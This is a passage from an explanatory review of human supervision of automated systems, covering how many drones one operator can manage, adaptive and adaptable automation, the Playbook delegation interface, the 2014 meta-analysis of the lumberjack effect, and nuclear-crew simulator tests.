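| Cummings and colleagues, combat drones | 4–5 | 3–5 | 5 |
| Lewis and colleagues, search munitions | 7–10 | 4–6 | 8 |
| Hilburn and colleagues, air traffic control | 6 | Not applicable | 11 |
| Cummings and Guerlain, Tomahawk missiles | 7–10 | 4–5 | 12 |

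The number of vehicles one person can supervise rises with automation, and the reviewers link the jump from about 5 to between 8 and 12 with management by exception. But their highest estimate, 12, comes from a system in which the operator still had to approve mission decisions. That system's missiles navigated entirely by themselves, as did the search munitions, so fully automating navigation may increase capacity more than weakening the operator's control over the mission.

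Designers cannot compare these estimates directly as measured limits. The reviewers assigned the levels afterwards, to experiments that other researchers had designed for different purposes, and in most of the experiments experts judged by observation whether performance was acceptable. Ruff and colleagues tested no more than four aircraft, so their figure may only reflect where they stopped. Air traffic controllers can handle 11 aircraft partly because each aircraft has a pilot on board. The missiles and munitions made fast one-way flights that left little time or fuel for anyone to intervene.

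The estimate of five combat drones came from a model that combined experimental data with penalties for fuel use, missed targets and delays. It predicted that performance would decline significantly beyond about five drones, and put the best number between two and four. An operator may therefore be able to control more drones than it makes sense to assign. How many to assign also depends on the number of targets and the penalty for missing one.

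Such estimates are too optimistic when they count only the time an operator spends on each vehicle. Suppose a drone works alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. One person could in theory keep five drones fully occupied, since $(60 + 15)/15 = 5$. If the operator takes an average of 25 seconds to notice that a drone needs help, each cycle lasts 100 seconds and the drone spends a quarter of it waiting, so five drones do only as much work as 3.75 drones would without the delay.

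Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise must include the time vehicles spend waiting for the operator, because these waits could cause the system to fail. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, because giving an instruction takes time, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs attention. In the experiment with four strike aircraft, Mitchell and colleagues found that this last cause accounted for most of the waiting. Quicker approvals would do little to reduce this kind of wait, and they expect it to set a clear upper limit on the number of vehicles per person.

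Better displays can raise that limit without taking decisions away from the operator. Porat and colleagues asked five operators with four to seven years' experience to monitor the condition of five simulated aircraft. When the display showed one aircraft at a time and operators had a paper list of normal readings, checking each aircraft took five minutes. When the display showed all five and marked each reading as normal, a warning or a fault, the time fell to two minutes. With this display, operators noticed most faults within about five seconds and did equally well with ten aircraft.

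The same operators took part in every version, at least a month apart, so practice may explain some of the improvement. They also got no faster at finding the cause of a fault, which had taken 13 minutes on average. Porat and colleagues concluded that one operator could monitor at most 15 aircraft with moderate automation, but only three when also managing the mission and the cameras. A claim that one person can "supervise" 15 drones may therefore refer only to monitoring.

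For more than three aircraft, the researchers compared one operator with a team in charge of the same number. Teams generally did better, except when the tasks were similar or the search areas overlapped. In those cases, a single operator avoided the effort of coordination. However, adding operators reduces the staff savings.

For civilian drones, the law has limited how many aircraft one person can operate more tightly than attention has. In June 2021, ASSURE (2021), a research alliance on drone safety, reported that US regulations prohibited one person from operating several aircraft in commercial and public safety work. Military designers, meanwhile, are moving the supervision of several aircraft into the cockpit. In *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026) present a design for managing several uncrewed aircraft from a fighter, and expect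 people to remain essential for defining objectives and setting priorities. Estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise may be too high for a pilot who is also flying a fighter if they come from operators at desks.

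## Experiments in which the level changes during the work

A level of automation that suits the average load can be wrong for most of a shift. Suppose an operator spends 8 seconds reviewing each proposal and receives three proposals a minute in quiet periods and nine in busy ones. Reviews take up 40% of the operator's time when it is quiet and 120% when it is busy. If quiet and busy periods are equally long, the average is a manageable 80%, but after ten busy minutes 15 proposals are still unanswered. Giving the machine more authority would prevent this backlog but leave the operator with even less to do in the quiet periods.

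Some researchers therefore stopped looking for one best level. Inagaki gives the example of an airliner, whose pilots usually steer and control the altitude themselves during take-off. They often let automation control the altitude in the climb and do both jobs in the cruise, then take back one job for the descent. If designers had to assign each job to either the pilots or automation for the whole flight, they would have four options, and Inagaki considers none of them practical.

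Fixed automation can also help at the wrong time. Wiener called automation "clumsy" when it adds work while the operator is busy or gives help that nobody needs. In an example from Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, an air traffic controller changes the runway during the last minutes of a descent, and the crew have to reprogram the flight computer when they are busiest.

Automation is *adaptable* if the person changes its level during use, and *adaptive* if the system does. *What to Automate* (2013) describes an autopilot that the pilot can adjust at any time as adaptable, and attributes many of automation's limitations to designers who fix its type and level in advance. Adaptive automation goes back to a 1974 project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. In that project, Rouse and others found that the pilot and computer sometimes chose courses of action that were each reasonable but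 conflicted. Rouse asked why a task should always belong to one of them if either could do it acceptably.

### What triggers a change

Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) divide the design of an adaptive system into how it changes its behaviour and how it detects that a change is due. The system might take over a whole task, take over part of one, or present information differently. Most of the research concerns what triggers the change.

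| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | An aircraft activates all its defences when a particular kind of attack run begins | Designers have to foresee the event, and it may not reflect how busy the operator is |
| Performance | Help arrives when the operator's accuracy drops below a threshold | The trouble has already started |
| Physiological signs | Pupil size or heart rate suggests a rising workload | Sensors can be expensive, oversensitive or unwelcome |
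| Model of the operator | A calculation predicts that the operator is about to fall behind | Real operators differ from the model |

A system can combine these triggers. Performance is the most direct sign that a person needs help, but Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo warn that measuring it can take tens of seconds to many minutes. In the busy period above, a two-minute delay would let three unanswered proposals build up before help arrived. Physiological signs respond faster, but by 2007 nobody had reliably shown that they would work in rough field conditions.

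Designers of an adaptive system have to decide how much authority the machine gets, as well as what triggers a change in level. When a critical event occurs, the system can act at once or prepare everything and wait for approval. The Aegis naval combat system has modes for both. In one, the system prepares the weapon automatically, but a person has to press the fire button. In another, it defends the ship without human involvement, because the crew may not have time to complete the necessary steps.

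### Rapid switching and surprises

An adaptive system can undo its own changes. Suppose the machine takes over a third of the proposals when the operator's load rises above 90% and returns them when the load drops below 90%. In the busy period, this cuts the load from 120% to 80%. The machine then returns the proposals, the load goes back up to 120%, and the cycle repeats. A designer could prevent this by having the machine return the proposals only when the load drops below 50%. The load would then stay at 80% until the end of the busy period, when it would fall to 27%.

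Inagaki describes several experiments on rapid switching. Scallen, Hancock and Duley switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and found that very short cycles disrupted performance. Parasuraman and others found in 1991 that switching had both benefits and drawbacks, while Glenn and others found that it did not harm flight management and sped up reactions in one task. Switching is evidently not always harmful, but designers need to test the intervals their system will produce.

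Surprise is harder to prevent. The rules for changing the level may be complicated, and an operator can easily mistake one condition for another that differs only slightly. Inagaki illustrates this with a cruise control system that keeps a set distance from the car ahead. When another car cuts in, the driver may assume that the system has detected it and will brake. If the system is still following the original car, neither the driver nor the system brakes. A display showing which car the system is following would reveal the misunderstanding.

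Similar confusion contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The pilots intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the computer was set to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. This confusion arose even though the aircraft had not changed its own level of automation. A system that does change its own level gives its operators one more thing to track.

### Automation that responds to the operator

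The best evidence for adaptive automation concerns workload. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment by Hilburn and others in which military air traffic controllers used a tool that worked out efficient descent paths. The tool was available either all the time, only in light traffic, or only in heavy traffic. Pupil and heart-rate measurements showed the greatest benefit when the tool was available only in heavy traffic.

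Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo also report an experiment on supervising robotic vehicles. Each participant had four jobs in a simulated reconnaissance mission:

- identifying targets seen by an uncrewed aircraft
- rerouting a ground vehicle when an obstacle blocked it
- answering messages, including questions about the situation
- noticing when icons changed on a map

The researchers compared three conditions, each with easier and harder versions of the message task. In the manual condition, participants identified every target themselves. In the static condition, software took over target identification at a set point in the mission, however well the participant was doing. In the adaptive condition, it took over only if the participant was noticing fewer than 50% of the changes on the map.

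Before the automation started, the number of changes participants noticed did not differ significantly between conditions. Afterwards, they noticed significantly more changes with either kind of automation than without it, and more with adaptive than with static automation. Their answers about the threat from enemy units followed the same pattern. They also rated their workload lower with either kind of automation than without it.

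The advantage over static automation is surprising because participants who stayed above the threshold had to keep identifying targets themselves. Perhaps the software hindered people who were coping well, or working on the targets kept them alert to the map. The results do not show which explanation is correct.

The experiment also offers little support for intermediate levels, because target identification was either manual or automatic. Automating that task is a form of information automation, so the results support giving information automation to people who are falling behind. The experiment does not test whether a person and a machine should share decisions.

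The trigger might be difficult to use outside the laboratory, because soldiers who already have too much to do would not welcome an extra task meant to measure how busy they are. The researchers suggest measuring performance on something that is already part of the job instead. Kaber and Riley had shown that a similar trigger can work, using performance on a secondary task to decide when to help with the main one.

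### Faults that leave little time

Under Inagaki's theory of take-off decisions, the computer has authority when a person has almost no time to act. In a 2000 experiment on faults in a simulated industrial process, Moray, Inagaki and Itoh also concluded that the automation must have final authority when time is critical.

Related work by the same three researchers shows why operators may resist this. Itoh and colleagues asked people to rate their trust in automation that could change its own level and make decisions under time pressure. Trust depended on how reliable the automation was. It fell when the automation made an error, and also when the automation was right but the person disagreed with it.

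In some cases the automation took safety actions without letting anyone intervene. People's trust held up when the automation was 100% reliable and tended to decline when it was highly but not perfectly reliable. No one can guarantee that a real safety system will be 100% reliable, so operators may come to distrust the automation in the situations where, according to the theory, they should let it act. Itoh and colleagues suggest that operators are more likely to accept such a system if they understand the situation it is responding to.

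### Delegation and the Playbook

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, propose that people should delegate to machines much as they delegate to other people. A manager can give a trusted assistant a one-line instruction or specify every step. A delegation interface likewise lets an operator assign tasks to automation in whatever detail suits the situation. This is a form of adaptable automation because the operator decides how much to hand over.

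For this to work, the operator and the machine need a shared model of the tasks, in which large tasks contain smaller ones. Playbook, the best-known design of this kind, is named after a sports team's book of plays. The coach calls a play by name, and the players already know roughly what to do. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning the missions of uncrewed combat aircraft, which includes a play called "Airfield Denial".

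To delegate this as a single play, the operator selects "Airfield Denial" and marks four places: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator then presses "Finish Plan". The task model defines the mission as flying in, attacking and flying out, possibly with an attack on air defences as well. The planning software works out the rest, including which aircraft to use. Miller says that as few as five selections can produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

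The operator can also delegate the same mission in detail:

1. Choose the particular aircraft.
2. Decide whether to include the attack on air defences.
3. Open the "Ingress" task, which covers flying in, and choose whether the aircraft fly in formation or dispersed.
4. Set limits on altitude during take-off, and specify the waypoints.
5. Continue down to the basic manoeuvres that the aircraft's own control software can perform.

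The operator can stop at any of these steps and leave the rest to the software. For example, an operator worried about one stretch of the route could specify only that stretch. If the instructions cannot work, perhaps because the target is too far away to reach with the available fuel, the software reports the problem.

The amount of detail in an instruction is separate from the machine's authority to act on it. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, notes that earlier versions of Playbook kept authority more or less constant. The software made a plan and submitted it for approval before or during execution. Miller proposes seven grades of authority, from none to full, that the operator could set separately for each part of a task. In a mission to photograph a target, for instance, the software might need approval to launch an aircraft, have full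 authority over the route, and only recommend how to take the picture.

Because no single number on the ten-level scale describes that arrangement, Miller and Parasuraman redefine a level of automation as a pattern of roles and permissions attached to tasks.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo summarise Miller and Parasuraman's argument about delegation as a trade-off between predictability and workload. Automation that changes itself is less predictable, while automation that the operator has to change creates more work. The trade-off also involves competence, meaning how well the person and machine together handle the situations they meet. A drone that always returns home when it meets an unexpected threat is easy to predict and needs no instructions, but it won't complete many missions. For it to complete more, either the operator has to give it more instructions or it has to make more choices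 that the operator did not specify.

Playbook lets the operator trade off workload against uncertainty separately for each instruction. The operator can call a single play, which takes little work but leaves them less sure of what the aircraft will do, or spend longer giving a detailed plan that removes much of that uncertainty.

### The RoboFlag experiments

The main tests of Playbook used RoboFlag, a computer game in which a person directs a team of robots to capture the other team's flag. Squire, Galster and Parasuraman report one in the proceedings *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference* (ed. Vincenzi, 2004). Nine people each played 45 games. In some games, they directed each robot by hand, pointing to where it should go. In others, they could only choose among three automated plays: circling in attack, circling in defence and patrolling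 the border. In the rest, they could use both methods.

| Control available | Average length of a game | Situation awareness, self-rated from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | 54.1 seconds | 82.0 |
| Automated plays only | 69.7 seconds | 70.6 |
| Both | 50.8 seconds | 70.8 |

Games were shortest when people had both methods, and Squire and colleagues present this as a benefit of flexibility. But the 3.3-second difference between both methods and manual control was not significant. People did clearly worse when they could not take over from the automated plays. The percentage of games won did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The times included lost games, so a shorter game was not necessarily better.

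Flexibility also had drawbacks. People rated their workload highest when both methods were available, and their situation awareness was about as low as with automated plays alone. They still directed the robots by hand 53% of the time, compared with 72% when they had no automated plays. Squire and colleagues suggest that deciding when to use each method may have created the extra work.

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three RoboFlag experiments, apparently including this one. In one of the others, a simple form of Playbook raised the success rate and shortened missions when people could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. A fixed plan should do badly in that kind of situation.

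The remaining experiment compared eight interfaces. The most restrictive made people direct robots one at a time from point to point. The most flexible let them choose among individual waypoints, plays and larger group plays, and apply the choice to any number of robots. People performed better with flexible interfaces when they directed four robots, but not when they directed eight.

This result is awkward for delegation, because an operator with eight robots needs the help more than one with four. The time spent choosing could explain it. Suppose a flexible interface adds 2 seconds of choosing to each instruction, and each robot needs two instructions a minute. The operator would then spend 16 seconds of every minute choosing with four robots and 32 seconds with eight. With eight robots, that leaves 28 seconds for watching the game and giving the instructions.

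In *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*, Furukawa tested this explanation with a computer model of the operator. Furukawa ran the model for 1,000 simulated minutes for each interface, with four robots and with eight. The simulation was based on the assumptions that people take longer to decide when they have more options, and that doubling the number of robots doubles the chance that the operator has to step in.

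Simulated workload was high with the most flexible interface, especially with eight robots, and the overall pattern was close to real players' ratings. The main exceptions were the interfaces that gave all the robots the same order, for which the model's estimates were much too low until Furukawa changed an assumption. The simulation supports the explanation but cannot prove it, because the burden of extra options was one of its inputs.

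In later work on drones, Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013) argue in *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* that delegation should aim for all the flexibility a human supervisor has. The results with eight robots suggest that operators also need a quick way to avoid using that flexibility. A short list of plays for busy periods, with the detailed options hidden, might keep most of the benefit seen with four robots without the drawbacks seen with eight.

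### Who should change the level

Billings and Woods argued in 1994 that adaptive systems may be a problem because operators cannot predict what the systems will do. Automation can already leave an operator unaware of what is happening, and automation that starts unexpectedly could make this worse. It might also increase the workload it was supposed to reduce, since the operator has to watch for changes as well as do the job.

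Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo reply that several simulation studies found the opposite. In their own experiment with robotic vehicles, adaptive automation improved situation awareness. They concede that this may not hold in practice. The simulation had only one automated task, which was either on or off, so participants had little to keep track of. Billings and Woods were concerned with aircraft, where several automated functions may change at once.

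Adaptable automation should be more predictable, because operators know what they have changed. Some experiments that Inagaki reviewed support this approach. Hancock, Arthur and Caird found that people managed resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves whether to automate a tracking task. Hilburn and others found a slight disadvantage when the computer changed the automation without the operator's approval.

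Other experiments in the same review favour letting the computer change the level. Harris and others found that leaving the change to people could be less beneficial when workload rose abruptly or unexpectedly. Tired people were also less likely to switch automation on when they were supposed to. These results support Rouse's warning that people have the least attention to spare for an aid when they need it most.

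A system can also suggest a change and let the operator decide. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* reports that people performed better during automated periods when the computer had suggested the automation than when it had imposed it. The researcher had expected suggestions to hurt performance when the automation helped with analysis or decisions, but found no evidence of this. However, the operator has to answer each suggestion, and someone too busy to approve a new route may also be too busy to decide whether the computer should choose routes.

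The US Army is still studying changes of level during the work. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* describes simulated tasks in which researchers can force a handover to automation or just alert the operator to switch it on. They can also vary the automation's reliability during a session, which would let them test whether people notice a failure soon after the level changes. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) examine how handovers and the system's transparency about what it is doing affect workload, situation awareness and trust.

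Operators can avoid some of the trade-off by choosing in advance. In the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an aid for Army helicopter crews, the crew can specify before a mission when automation should take over. They decide while they have time, and the changes are less likely to surprise them because they set the conditions themselves. The system passed simulator and flight tests. However, the conditions cover only situations that the crew foresaw.

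## The 2014 meta-analysis of eighteen experiments

Laboratory experiments on levels and stages of automation had produced conflicting results, and most were too small to be conclusive by themselves. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey therefore statistically combined the results of 18 experiments in a meta-analysis published in 2014.

The researchers were testing the lumberjack effect, the hypothesis that more automation improves routine performance but makes performance worse when the automation fails. The name comes from the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. They also expected more automation to reduce both workload and situation awareness.

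The 2014 meta-analysis came out of a NASA project to develop software that could predict how astronauts would perform with different kinds of automation on a space station's robotic arm (Sebok, Wickens and Gacy, 2011, *Automation for Human-Robotic Interaction*). Wickens, Li and three other researchers on that project published a first meta-analysis of stages and levels in 2010, and the same NASA grant paid for the 2014 one.

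Designers would benefit from knowing the shape of the trade-off as well as its direction. If performance after a failure dropped only beyond a certain level of automation, they could automate up to that level without that loss.

### Putting systems in order

Onnasch and colleagues used *degree of automation*, a rank order that combines stage and level, to compare experiments as different as an air-defence task and a space capsule. A higher level within a stage counts as more automation, and so does a later stage. A system with higher levels at more stages ranks above one with lower levels at fewer stages.

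These rules cannot rank every pair of systems. Suppose one drone control station predicts every threat but gives no help with routes, while another predicts only some threats but recommends a route. The first has more information automation and the second has more decision automation, so neither ranks higher. None of the 18 experiments compared two such systems, so the meta-analysis can't show whether a designer with a limited budget should spend it on information automation or decision automation.

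Onnasch and colleagues sorted the measurements into six groups. Return-to-manual performance covered only cases in which the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. Situation awareness covered answers to questions about the state of the task and errors such as following wrong advice, which the researchers took as a sign that people had lost track of what was happening.

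### From significant differences to correlations

Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment by performance, giving two conditions different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant. They then used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to measure how well this ranking matched the ranking by degree of automation. Most meta-analyses instead average effect sizes, which measure how large a difference is compared with the variation between people. The original papers rarely reported effect sizes, so requiring them would have excluded many experiments.

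Suppose an experiment compares three aids for routing drones. The first predicts threats, the second also recommends a route, and the third also flies it, so their degrees of automation are 1, 2 and 3. Operators finish significantly sooner with the third aid than with either of the others, which do not differ significantly. The first two aids therefore share a performance rank of 1.5, and the third has rank 3.

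Tau compares the conditions in pairs. Let $N$ be the number of pairs, $C$ the number in which the more automated condition did better, $D$ the number in which it did worse, and $T$ the number of ties in performance. The version of the formula that reproduces the published values is:

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{N(N-T)}} = \frac{2-0}{\sqrt{3 \times 2}} \approx 0.82$$

A score of +1 means performance improved with every step up in automation, and −1 means it got worse with every step. If the automation then broke down and operators who had used the third aid did significantly worse than the others, the score for return to manual would be −0.82.

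The score does not depend on how much better or worse people did. It would be +0.82 whether the third aid saved one second or one minute. An experiment with only two conditions scores +1 or −1 if the difference is significant, however small. Onnasch and colleagues then averaged the scores across experiments, weighting them equally regardless of how many people took part.

This method is also poorly suited to testing whether a middle level is best. Suppose operators do significantly better with the second aid than with the first or third, which tie. Performance improves with more automation in one pair and worsens in another, so tau is zero. The experiment would count as showing no relationship, even though it strongly supported an intermediate level.

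### The averages

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance on the main task | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Routine performance on a second task | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Return-to-manual performance on a second task | 3 | 0 | none |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
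| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The result for routine performance is the most secure. Twelve of the 16 experiments had positive scores, three scored zero, and one had a negative score. In that experiment, people spent extra time checking an imperfect aid's routes. Return-to-manual performance got worse with more automation in five of nine experiments. Three scored at or near zero, and one had a positive score of 0.33.

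The evidence that more automation lowers workload is weaker than the paper's reported p-value of 0.056 suggests. The paper gives a test statistic of −1.28 for 12 experiments, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11. In six experiments, more automation was associated with lower workload, but in two it was strongly associated with higher workload.

The p-value for situation awareness is right at the conventional threshold of 0.05. The paper's table gives 0.049 and the text gives 0.04, while the test statistic implies almost exactly 0.05. All these tests were one-tailed, meaning that they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values, and neither workload nor situation awareness would then be close to significant. In the NASA talk *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) called the effect on situation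 awareness weak, though significant, and warned that the correlation between situation awareness and performance need not be causal.

For routine performance on a second task, the text also gives a different average (+0.03) from the table (+0.29). The individual scores average 0.29, so the figure in the text is probably a typo. Even so, five of the eight experiments scored zero.

Some of the scores may reflect the presence of automation rather than its degree. When an experiment included a manual condition, Onnasch and colleagues ranked it as the lowest degree of automation. The capsule experiment, which had a manual group and three aided groups, scored −0.71 for situation awareness. The formula gives exactly this value if the manual group did best and the three aided groups tied. That matches the responses to the wrong diagnosis, when all three aided groups did about equally badly. This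 result shows that situation awareness was worse with an aid, but not that it worsened further as the degree of automation increased.

### The boundary between information and action

Onnasch and colleagues then looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger. The stage of automation made a clear difference, but the kind of participant, the number of tasks and the design of the display did not. In six experiments, the less automated systems only gathered or analysed information, while the more automated ones also helped to select or carry out actions. In these experiments, the average correlation between degree of automation and routine performance was +0.68, and the correlation with return-to-manual performance was −0.90.

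They explain this with the generation effect, the finding that people remember things better when they produce them themselves. The National Research Council panel had made the same argument about active choices.

However, the −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, because the other four did not measure return-to-manual performance. One is the capsule experiment, which scored −0.82. The other, which scored −1, tested people who had lost sleep. Manzey, Onnasch and Juliane Reichenbach carried out both, so the result has no confirmation from another research group.

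In the capsule experiment, manual skill suffered only in the group whose aid had carried out the actions, not in the group whose aid had just recommended them. The loss therefore appeared one stage later than the proposed boundary.

The situation awareness data don't support the explanation either. Only three of the six experiments have a score for it, and the scores are 0, 0 and −0.71. Their average of −0.24 is no stronger than the average of −0.29 across all 11 experiments. Onnasch and colleagues also found the boundary after examining several possible influences, so it is more likely to be a chance finding than if they had predicted it and tested nothing else.

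Results left out of the correlation provide better evidence for the boundary. In three of the six experiments, those on air defence, the battlefield and aircraft icing, wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only provided information. But the automation gave bad advice instead of breaking down, so these results do not count as return-to-manual performance. They are also missing from the situation awareness scores, although the researchers had said that following wrong advice would count there.

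Li's experiment with a simulated robotic arm provides further support, although Onnasch and colleagues did not include it in the six. Wickens reports that participants moved the arm by hand, by hand with a line showing the recommended path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. After six trials without an error, the system used the wrong coordinates and the line led into a table. Participants using the autopilot had performed best on the routine trials but did worst on this one. The line alone had improved routine performance compared with manual control, and it reduced performance only slightly when it was wrong.

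### What remains of the advice to choose a middle level

Onnasch and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on any simple rule that medium degrees of automation are best. They found no safe threshold, since each increase in automation seems to bring some risk of worse performance after a failure. Instead of a general preference for intermediate levels, they advise designers to keep people at least somewhat involved in choosing and carrying out actions when it matters how well those people take over.

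This is compatible with most arrangements that people call intermediate. An operator who picks from a list of routes is involved in the choice, and one who approves a single route is involved to a lesser extent. The meta-analysis doesn't separate management by consent from management by exception, so it gives no reason to prefer consent.

It also doesn't rule out that a middle degree is best for a particular system. A steady trade-off can still have its best point in the middle, depending on how quickly the benefits and costs change. Suppose three versions of a system have these losses, in arbitrary units:

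| Degree of automation | Loss per task when the automation works | Loss per task when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 20 |
| Middle | 3 | 40 |
| High | 2 | 200 |

Every step up improves routine work and makes failures worse, as the lumberjack effect predicts. If $q$ is the probability of a failure on a given task, the middle version beats the low one when

$$3(1-q) + 40q < 5(1-q) + 20q$$

which is true when $q$ is below 1 in 11. The same calculation shows that the high version beats the middle one when $q$ is below 1 in 161. Between those two failure rates, the middle version is best. A designer needs to know the sizes of the losses to find this range, and rank correlations do not provide them.

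Onnasch and colleagues acknowledge that their ranks could not show whether the trade-off was a straight line or a curve, and that treating every difference as either significant or not may have hidden real trends. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, which their method then records as a tie.

### Participants and later evidence

Most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments recruited anyone else, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. The four experiments' scores for routine performance were −0.82, 0, 0 and +1, which average close to zero. Only one of the four measured return-to-manual performance, and it found no effect of the degree of automation.

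Onnasch and colleagues reported that expertise did not change the trade-off, but with so few experiments they could hardly have told whether it did. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the findings may be useful for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours. They object to applying the findings to complex work, and they doubt that the ranking method can support conclusions about the effects of automation.

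No later synthesis appears to have repeated the analysis with newer experiments, though recent meta-analyses address related questions. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) covers only partial driving automation, in which the car handles steering and speed while the driver supervises. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) covers adaptive automation and reports that it reduces workload and moderately improves performance.

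A large new experiment does support one part of the lumberjack effect. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task. For half the students, the automation highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether the aircraft would come too close. For the other half, the automation resolved the conflicts itself. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts.

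Students with the highlighting aid resolved the missed conflicts faster. The experiment had 102 people in each group, compared with 14 in the capsule experiment, so it is much stronger evidence that recovery is slower when automation also selects and carries out actions. But it compared only two systems, so it cannot show at what level of automation between them recovery starts to slow.

Griffiths and colleagues also found that, with either aid, students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload was above their own average. A lower degree of automation could therefore lose some of its advantage during a failure if it leaves the operator much busier.

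How much harm a failure does may also depend on what the operator can see. Wickens describes an experiment by Fitri Trapsilawati with 48 people with air traffic control experience. A decision aid recommended how to resolve conflicts between aircraft. It gave only good advice for several blocks of trials, then recommended a manoeuvre that would cause a conflict with another aircraft. Half the participants also had a display that showed the aircraft's altitudes in profile.

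The display improved routine performance slightly and greatly reduced the harm from the first bad recommendation. People with the display also had better situation awareness. The experiment did not test what happens when an information aid fails, so it does not show whether a good display removes the disadvantage of decision automation or only reduces it. But both groups used an aid with the same degree of automation, so designers can make failures less harmful without giving the operator more of the decisions.

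## Tests with professional operators in realistic simulators

Most participants in the 2014 meta-analysis were students who had learned a simple task a few hours earlier. Professional operators have years of training, written procedures and colleagues who may notice a mistake, all of which could protect them from the losses seen in the laboratory. But if their automation has worked for years without trouble, they may check it less than a student would. Only experiments with professionals can show which influence is stronger.

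In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the lumberjack effect among licensed nuclear crews. In this effect, more automation helps routine work but makes failures worse. The data came from a 2002 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway, whose full-scope simulator reproduces the behaviour of a whole power plant. The experiment's designers had not planned it as a test of the effect, and this later caused some of the disagreement about its results.

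### A stuck valve in a reactor

Nuclear operators do much of their work by following written procedures step by step. A computerised procedure system shows the steps on a screen and can do some of that work for them. Eight crews used such a system in four conditions, one manual and three with increasing degrees of automation. Every crew worked in every condition, so an unusually good crew could not make one condition look better.

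Each scenario had three phases:

1. The crew spent about 30 minutes testing the plant's pressure relief system, which meant opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The automated procedure could not continue, because the plant did not meet the conditions for the next step.
2. A disturbance, such as a leak or a pump failure, brought the relief system into action. Ideally, the crew would quickly close a block valve to shut off the stuck one, before the temperature fell rapidly and the reactor lost coolant.
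3. The reactor shut down automatically, which opened the relief valves again. The crew had to close the block valve as soon as possible.

Each of the four scenarios had a different stuck valve and a different disturbance, and the researchers assigned scenarios to conditions at random. Some crews never found the remedy, so the task was hard enough to reveal differences. However, after the first scenario the crews probably expected another stuck valve, so the experiment tested how well they handled a fault more than how well they handled surprise.

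The researchers measured response time, task performance, workload and situation awareness. For situation awareness, they asked operators after each scenario to rate how important eight plant readings had been, from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important), and compared the ratings with those of experts. Operators also rated how well they had cooperated with the automation and how out of the loop they had felt. The table combines the published findings with statistics from Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*.

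| Measure | Result as automation increased |
|---|---|
| Response time | No significant difference |
| Task performance | No significant difference |
| Workload | No significant difference |
| Situation awareness | Better (p = 0.05) |
| Cooperation with the automation, as rated by operators | Worse (p = 0.01) |
| Feeling out of the loop, as rated by operators | Worse (p < 0.01) |

The lumberjack effect predicts that more automation will lead to slower and poorer responses to failures, lower workload and worse situation awareness. None of these appeared, and situation awareness improved instead. But the operators reported more difficulty working with the more automated versions, which fits the predicted pattern.

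The mismatch may be due to the amount of data. The statistics imply that about 22 operators gave ratings, but the researchers could compare response times for only eight crews. The ratings could therefore have revealed a problem that the performance measures were too imprecise to detect. Alternatively, the operators may have disliked an unfamiliar system that did them no harm.

### Five objections to the experiment

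Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of the four researchers had worked on the 2014 meta-analysis. Jamieson and Skraaning answered them in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and stood by their conclusions.

The simplest objection is that the experiment did not measure routine performance, as Jamieson and Skraaning had stated. This objection is correct, because the lumberjack effect is a trade-off between routine performance and responses to faults, and an experiment that measures only the responses cannot show whether the trade-off exists. It can still show whether those responses get worse with more automation, which is the side of the trade-off that matters most for safety.

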